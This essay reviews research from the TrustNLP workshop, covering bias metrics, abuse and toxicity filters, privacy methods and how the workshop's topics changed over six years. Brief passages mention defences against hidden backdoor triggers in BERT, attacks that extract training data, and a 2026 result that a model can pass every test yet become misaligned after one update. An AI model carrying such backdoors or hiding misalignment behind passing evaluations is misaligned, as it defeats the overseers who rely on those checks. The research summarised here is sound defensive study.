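In *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms*, Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah (2023) studied implicit harm, meaning sentences that demean a group without slurs or open abuse. They tested 24 models, including BERT and GPT-2, on 6,541 sentences about 13 groups, such as women, Muslims, Native Americans and people with disabilities. GPT-3 had written the sentences, and human annotators had rated each from 1 (clearly benign) to 5 (very harmful).

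The metric is based on perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a sentence a lower probability. Hosseini and colleagues divided each sentence's perplexity by its harm rating, then compared the results for every harmful sentence with those for every benign one. The safety score is the share of these pairs in which the harmful sentence has the higher result, with ties counting half. A score of 1 would mean that the model always rated the harmful sentence as less likely. Every model scored below 0.5 for every group, which the paper describes as far worse than ideal.

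Despite these low scores, the paper's own perplexities show that harmful sentences were on average less likely than benign ones in every family of models. The scores are low largely because the paper divides each sentence's perplexity by its harm rating. For GPT-2, a typical benign sentence has a perplexity of about 31 and a typical harmful one about 39. If their ratings are 1 and 5, the results are 31 and 8, which makes the harmful sentence appear much more likely. Dividing by the rating was supposed to emphasise harm, but a sentence rated 5 must have more than five times the perplexity of one rated 1 before it counts in the model's favour.

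Comparisons between models are less affected, because the same ratings were used for every model. The paper's best-known finding is one of these comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues recommend making a model deeper (more layers) rather than wider (more numbers in each layer's representation of a word). Among 24 small copies of BERT, the safety score correlated at −0.92 with width and only −0.10 with depth, but the scores covered a narrow range, from 0.283 to 0.322. In the original GPT-2 models, depth and width had almost the same negative correlation with safety, about −0.55, although small copies of GPT-2 did slightly better with more depth. The advice would matter most for models like ChatGPT, but it has the least support in GPT-2, the model in the study most closely related to ChatGPT.

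### Filters that penalise the wrong people

Abuse filters can harm the groups they are meant to protect. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues, 2022) audited a model that Twitter used to score English tweets that came close to breaking its rules. Twitter left high-scoring tweets up but stopped recommending them to people who didn't follow the author.

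The auditors, who worked at Twitter, collected tweets that the model had scored as abusive but human annotators had not. They then trained a simple program to predict these false alarms from the words in a tweet, and read through the 350 words that most influenced its predictions. Many were names of identities, such as "gay", "muslim" and "deaf". Others were slurs that the targeted groups sometimes reclaim, or words such as "racist" that people use in counterspeech (replies that object to abuse). Tweets that call out racism could therefore reach fewer people.

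Twitter's training data contained too many abusive examples of these words because the company looked for abuse when it chose tweets to label. Yee and colleagues added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets containing the words and retrained the model. For each word, they measured how often the model gives an abusive tweet without the word a higher score than a harmless tweet with it. The gap between the best and worst words shrank from 0.317 to 0.264. The team calls the gains in fairness minimal and couldn't find out why some words improved while others got worse.

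The audit probably misses some of the problem. It treats the annotators' majority vote as the truth, so if most annotators mistake a reclaimed slur for abuse and the model does too, the model is scored as correct. The keyword list also can't show who wrote a tweet or whether "racist" appeared in a reply to abuse.

Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, examined how several widely used tools treat disability. Four rate a text's sentiment from negative to positive, and two versions of Toxic-BERT rate its toxicity. TextBlob, a free sentiment tool, gives "My neighbour is a tall person" a score of 0.00 and "My neighbour is a blind person" a score of −0.50.

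To test this, Venkit and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates, such as "I am a … student", and filled them with different terms to make 1,920 sentences. The table gives the average change in score when a term is added to a sentence. A negative change means that the sentiment tools rated the sentence as more negative, while a positive change means that Toxic-BERT rated it as more toxic.

| Tool | Everyday terms ("deaf") | Clinical terms ("hearing loss") | Ordinary adjectives ("new") | Terms for non-disabled people |
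|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.05 | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Google Cloud | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| TextBlob | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| DistilBERT | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Toxic-BERT, original | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Toxic-BERT, "unbiased" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Venkit and colleagues conclude that all six show significant bias. The case against Google's tool is weak, because ordinary adjectives lowered its score more than disability terms did. The cases against the other five are more convincing. In a separate test on real posts from Reddit and Twitter, the original Toxic-BERT gave an average toxicity of 0.48 to posts with everyday disability terms, and 0.08 to the same posts with terms for non-disabled people. A forum that hid posts scoring above a set toxicity level could hide deaf people's posts about their own lives.

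The paper attributes these associations to training, but that can't be the whole explanation, because VADER works from a list of words and a set of rules. It probably marks down "hearing loss" because it treats "loss" as negative everywhere. Editing the list could correct that, but Toxic-BERT would need new training data, which may not help much, judging by Twitter's experience.

None of these three papers examined text written by a chat model. Yee's and Venkit's teams tested programs that judge what people write, and Hosseini's team measured the probability that models assigned to existing sentences. A chatbot could do well on all three tests and still politely steer a deaf student away from a career in medicine.

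### What a bias test measures

*This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023), a non-archival paper presented the same day, critically examined 90 tests of bias in language models, taken from 77 papers. For each test, it recorded what the test's creators meant by bias, how a good model should behave, and how the test measured departures from that behaviour.

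In one test, a model fills in the missing country in a sentence about where pirates come from, and counts as biased if it prefers some countries to others. But a model with no prejudice might still prefer Somalia to Austria, because Somalia has a coast and Austria doesn't. Whether that preference is acceptable depends on the model's intended use, which the test needs to specify.

In 11% of the bias tests it was unclear what bias the researchers were studying, and in 22% it was unclear what a good result would be. In 71%, the researchers gave no reason for the words they used to stand for a group, and in 20% they didn't list those words. About a quarter of the tests compared how positive or negative a model's text was about different groups, which misses flattering stereotypes, such as that Asian people are good at maths. In 68%, the researchers tested only the underlying model, although nobody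 had shown that its scores predict how a product built on it behaves.

The review covers tests of models that generate text, so its figures don't apply directly to the work on filters. Its warning about sentiment is relevant to Venkit's study, although the desired outcome there is at least clear, since calling a neighbour blind instead of tall shouldn't make a sentence more toxic. Hosseini and colleagues followed most of the review's recommendations by defining the harm, naming the groups and stating what an ideal score would be, but their metric still had a serious flaw in its arithmetic. In models like GPT-2, they also found only weak correlations (−0.35 to 0.20) between their metric and five other measures of harm to women. They took this as a sign that their metric captures something the others don't, but it could equally mean that the metric doesn't capture much.

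In another workshop paper, Fanny Jourdan and colleagues trained more than 200 models to predict people's occupations from short biographies, using samples of different sizes. With small samples, common measures of gender bias gave conflicting results and were sometimes unreliable.

Researchers have reused some older tests on LLMs. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) uses sentences from WinoBias, a 2018 test of gender stereotypes about jobs whose reliability other researchers had questioned by 2021. One prompt asks the model to fill in one pronoun in a sentence where a secretary asks a mover when somebody is available. The sentence doesn't show whether that person is the secretary or the mover, so the answer "he" may reflect a stereotype about movers or the absence of one about secretaries.

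## How far the workshop had turned to large language models, and what followed

The organisers began their 2023 introduction with LLMs, but most of the papers were about something else. Of the 28 archival papers in the *Proceedings of the 3rd Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing*, two mention ChatGPT in the title or abstract. Six mention at least one of GPT-3, ChatGPT and OPT-175B, an open model about as large as GPT-3. A looser count, which includes every title or abstract containing "LLM" or "large language model", gives eight papers (29%). Either count could miss a paper that tested an LLM without mentioning it in the abstract.

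About half of the other 20 papers concern programs that sort text into categories, such as Twitter's abuse model. Two more deal with word embeddings. One proposes a measure of how much human collaboration goes into each language's Wikipedia, and another reports what people think of machine translations of their social media posts. The 16 non-archival papers on ACL's conference page show no greater shift to LLMs. Three mention LLMs, and none mentions ChatGPT.

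Some of the methods could not have run on ChatGPT. IMBERT, by Xuanli He and colleagues, defends against hidden trigger words that an attacker has trained a model to respond to. It finds suspicious words using the model's internal calculations, and OpenAI did not give outsiders access to those in ChatGPT.

### Privacy before and after prompts

The privacy papers ranged from methods for word embeddings to a problem that exists only because people write prompts.

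Arnold, Yesilbas and Weinzierl (2023), in *Driving Context into Text-to-Text Privatization*, worked on disguising a text before anyone trains a model on it. Word embeddings can be treated as points in a space, with similar words close together. The method moves a word's point by a random amount and publishes whichever word is nearest to the new position, so "nurse" might become "doctor". It relies on a form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about an input:

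P(w → v) / P(w′ → v) ≤ e^(ε × d(w, w′))

Here w and w′ are two words the writer might have used, v is the published word, and d is the distance between w and w′. A smaller ε means more noise. If ε is 1 and the two words are 0.5 apart, neither is more than 1.65 times as likely as the other to produce v, so a reader who sees v learns little about which one the writer used. The limit is looser for words that are farther apart. It applies to each word separately, and the limits multiply over a whole sentence.

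An ordinary embedding has a single point for "bank", so adding noise can replace a river bank with a financial term. Arnold and colleagues gave each meaning its own point and used the neighbouring words to choose a meaning before adding noise. They then trained BERT on the disguised text to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two passages, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. BERT scored 68.9% with the original text, 60.1% with the ordinary method and 64.2% with separate meanings. The abstract reports a gain of 6.05%, which is the 4.2-point difference between the two methods as a share of BERT's score with the original text.

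At the stricter of two privacy settings, disguising the text still lowered BERT's average score on eight language tasks from 0.81 to 0.61 when the method treated a word's different meanings separately, and to 0.54 when it did not. The method also relied on an older technology. It needs a fixed list of points to search, whereas BERT and its successors compute a new representation of a word each time it appears. Research on private rewriting continued nonetheless, and *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization* (2025) cites both papers that Arnold's team presented in Toronto.

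In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, Nishant Subramani, Sasha Luccioni and two colleagues looked for personal information in the text that LLMs train on. They used definitions from several countries to classify such information by type and risk. They then searched C4 and the Pile, two large collections of training text, for high-risk items such as email addresses and credit card numbers. *What's In My Big Data?*, released later in 2023, based its search patterns for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses on theirs.

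In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested whether models repeat personal information from their training text. They used 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses found in the Pile and checked by hand, and gave six models trained on the Pile the text that came just before each item. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest reproduced 2.7%. For email addresses alone, the largest model's rate was almost 20%.

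Some of these could be good guesses, since a person's email address can often be worked out from their name and employer. The test also starts from the original passage, which an outsider may not have. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, but Subramani and colleagues needed training text they could search, which few developers publish.

The two privacy papers closest to the way people use ChatGPT were non-archival. A company can adapt an LLM to a task by putting solved examples in the prompt, such as real customer complaints labeled with the correct category. Haonan Duan and colleagues showed that an outsider may be able to tell whether a particular record is one of those examples, because the model is much more confident about them. They found that this risk was higher than for equally useful models that were trained further on the data. Combining the answers from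 several versions of the prompted model reduced the risk.

Ashwinee Panda and colleagues used a similar combination to provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Their system collects answers based on different sets of examples, adds noise to the vote counts and releases only the winning answer. If each customer's record is in only one set, removing it changes at most one vote, and the noise can hide a change that small. Performance on four benchmarks fell by less than 2%. Arnold's team also used differential privacy, but Panda's method was less destructive because it added noise to the vote counts and left the text unchanged.

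### The organisers' count of six years

In August 2026 Gupta and colleagues, most of whom have organised the workshop, labelled all 144 archival papers from its six editions by trust dimension. One of them labelled every paper from its title and abstract, and two LLMs, Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0, did the same independently. A paper could have several labels or none. All three gave identical labels to 87 papers (60%). For the rest, the human labeller chose the final labels after looking at the LLMs' labels.

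The table gives the final counts, with each count's share of that year's papers.

| Trust dimension | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 2 (25%) | 3 (38%) | 6 (21%) | 6 (29%) | 7 (18%) | 6 (15%) |
| Robustness | 0 | 0 | 6 (21%) | 5 (24%) | 8 (21%) | 8 (20%) |
| Privacy | 1 (13%) | 0 | 6 (21%) | 0 | 1 (3%) | 1 (2%) |
| Machine ethics and safety | 0 | 2 (25%) | 3 (11%) | 3 (14%) | 3 (8%) | 9 (22%) |
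| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 (21%) | 5 (24%) | 14 (37%) | 13 (32%) |
| Explainability | 5 (63%) | 4 (50%) | 2 (7%) | 3 (14%) | 2 (5%) | 13 (32%) |
| All archival papers | 8 | 8 | 28 | 21 | 38 | 41 |

Some figures in the review's text don't match its own counts. Truthfulness accounts for 34% of papers in 2025 and 2026 combined, not the 37% stated in the abstract, which is the figure for 2025 alone. Gupta and colleagues call fairness the most stable dimension, and the number of fairness papers has hardly changed since 2023, but their share in 2026 was about half what it was in the first two editions.

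Each LLM matched the human author on more than 90% of the yes-or-no decisions about labels. But most labels don't apply to most papers, so somebody who answered "no" every time would match 82% of the final decisions. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.88 for privacy with both LLMs, about 0.66 for truthfulness, and only about 0.52 for machine ethics and safety.

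The counts depend on who labels the papers. The human author put Khatun and Brown's study of GPT-3 under machine ethics and safety, but Sonnet put it under truthfulness, and the review's text also discusses it as a paper on truthfulness. Moving it would raise the 2023 truthfulness count from six to seven.

### Do trust topics follow new models?

Gupta and colleagues argue that the workshop's topics change in response to notable events in AI, with ChatGPT as their clearest example. Robustness and truthfulness went from no papers to six each in 2023, and privacy went from none in 2022 to six. If ChatGPT caused these increases, many of the new papers should be about ChatGPT or similar models. The table gives the counts for the 2023 papers under each label, using the two counting rules for abstracts and titles.

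| Trust dimension | Papers in 2023 | Name GPT-3, ChatGPT or OPT-175B | Mention LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Machine ethics and safety | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Privacy | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Robustness | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairness | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Explainability | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The argument fits the work on truthfulness well but doesn't fit the work on robustness at all. The robustness papers cover attacks on models for Tibetan and Chinese and the defence of BERT against hidden triggers, and one surveys over 100 papers on extracting training data from pretrained models. This line of research was well established and would probably have continued without ChatGPT, though ChatGPT may have made a workshop on trust a more attractive place to send such papers.

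The first two editions were also so small that they could have missed a topic by chance. If six robustness papers were distributed at random among the 44 papers of the first three editions, all six would fall in 2023 about 5% of the time. The figure is the same for truthfulness. For privacy, which had one paper in 2021, a split at least as lopsided would happen about 19% of the time. Chance could therefore easily explain the rise in privacy papers, but it is a weaker explanation for the other two topics.

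The workshop's move to the main ACL conference in 2023 may have brought in more authors and different ones. The host conference can't be the only reason for the workshop's size, though, because the 2025 edition was held with the North American chapter's conference and still published 38 papers.

A comparison with other conferences could help separate these causes. Gupta and colleagues had Sonnet label 2,169 papers from four large conferences in the field, and found that TrustNLP's mix of topics was close to the average. They selected those papers by searching titles for about 30 terms, such as "privacy" and "hallucination", so the choice of terms partly determined the mix. Their results also combine all the years. A yearly breakdown would be much more informative, because growth could not explain a sudden rise in robustness papers at conferences that were already large in 2022.

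The argument is hard to refute in its general form because companies release notable models every year, so any change in the workshop's topics will follow one. Privacy fell from six papers to none in 2024, even though companies were still releasing new models. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they identified the pattern in hindsight and cannot say whether it will continue.

Authors can also send privacy papers to PrivateNLP, a specialised workshop. Its sixth edition met in Albuquerque in 2025, as TrustNLP did that year (*Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop on Privacy in Natural Language Processing*, 2025). Its seventh was at ACL 2026, again alongside TrustNLP, according to RC Trust's *where language models meet their blind spots*. A low number of privacy papers at TrustNLP is therefore a poor measure of interest in privacy across the field.

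### The editions of 2024 to 2026

Paper titles give a rough measure of the workshop's turn to LLMs. In 2023, 2 of the 28 archival titles contained "LLM" or "large language" (7%). The figure was 7 of 21 in 2024 (33%), 15 of 38 in 2025 (39%) and about half of the 41 in 2026. The largest jump came in 2024, the year after the organisers put LLMs at the top of their introduction. Some of that jump may be a change in vocabulary, as authors began to write "LLM" instead of "pretrained language model".

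The 2024 edition was smaller. According to TrustNLP's *The Fourth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2024), the organisers accepted 40 of 44 submissions, a much higher rate than in 2023, but 19 of the accepted papers were non-archival. Gupta and colleagues describe 2024 as the year when researchers began to study conflicts between the aims of trustworthy NLP. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues found that making a model fairer did not reliably make it easier to explain, or vice versa. Minh Duc Bui and Katharina von der Wense examined adapters, small add-on modules that developers train instead of the whole model. Adapters saved training time with little loss of accuracy, but their effect on fairness varied between groups, and in some settings they made an existing bias worse.

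The organisers had been asking for this kind of research since 2021, but it didn't become the norm. In the review's final labels, 2 of the 28 papers from 2023 have more than one trust dimension, as do 4 of 21 from 2024, 1 of 38 from 2025 and about a quarter of those from 2026. This measure is generous, since a paper can deal with two aims without examining any conflict between them.

The organisers rewrote the list of suggested topics around LLMs for 2025, and eight of the eleven topics in TrustNLP's *The 5th Workshop on Trustworthy NLP* (2025) mention them. Truthfulness was the largest dimension that year, with papers on hallucination in text, images and video and on how well models estimate their own uncertainty. The 2026 call from ACL opens with LLMs and agents that write code and browse the web, but only two of its thirteen topics mention LLMs. It also repeats the 2021 list of aims word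 for word. The fewer mentions may simply mean that the organisers went back to an older list, since LLMs were more prominent than ever in the titles of accepted papers.

The largest change in 2026 was the return of explainability, which rose from two papers to 13. In 2021, explaining a model mostly meant showing which words had led a classifier to its answer. Most of the 2026 papers examine or alter the calculations inside an LLM. One method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal numbers to see whether they contain some piece of information. Another is activation steering, which means changing those numbers while the model runs to see how its output changes. A few of the 13 are closer to the older kind, including one that compares models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by people.

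Here too, the count from a single workshop can mislead. TrustNLP had only two papers on explainability in 2025, but research on the subject continued elsewhere. BlackboxNLP (2025), a workshop on analysing what happens inside neural networks, held its eighth edition that November. Some of the rise in 2026 may come from authors choosing a different venue.

Yavuz Faruk Bakman and colleagues proved in a 2026 paper that tests of a model's answers cannot guarantee its behaviour after further training. A model can pass every such test and still become severely misaligned after a single harmless-looking update, which is a strong reason to look inside models. But internal evidence can also mislead. Subramanyam Sahoo and colleagues found that probes that seemed to distinguish kinds of reasoning had instead picked up the format of the tasks. Zacharie Bugaud found that changing the numbers in one layer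 easily damaged a model's recall of facts but rarely repaired it.
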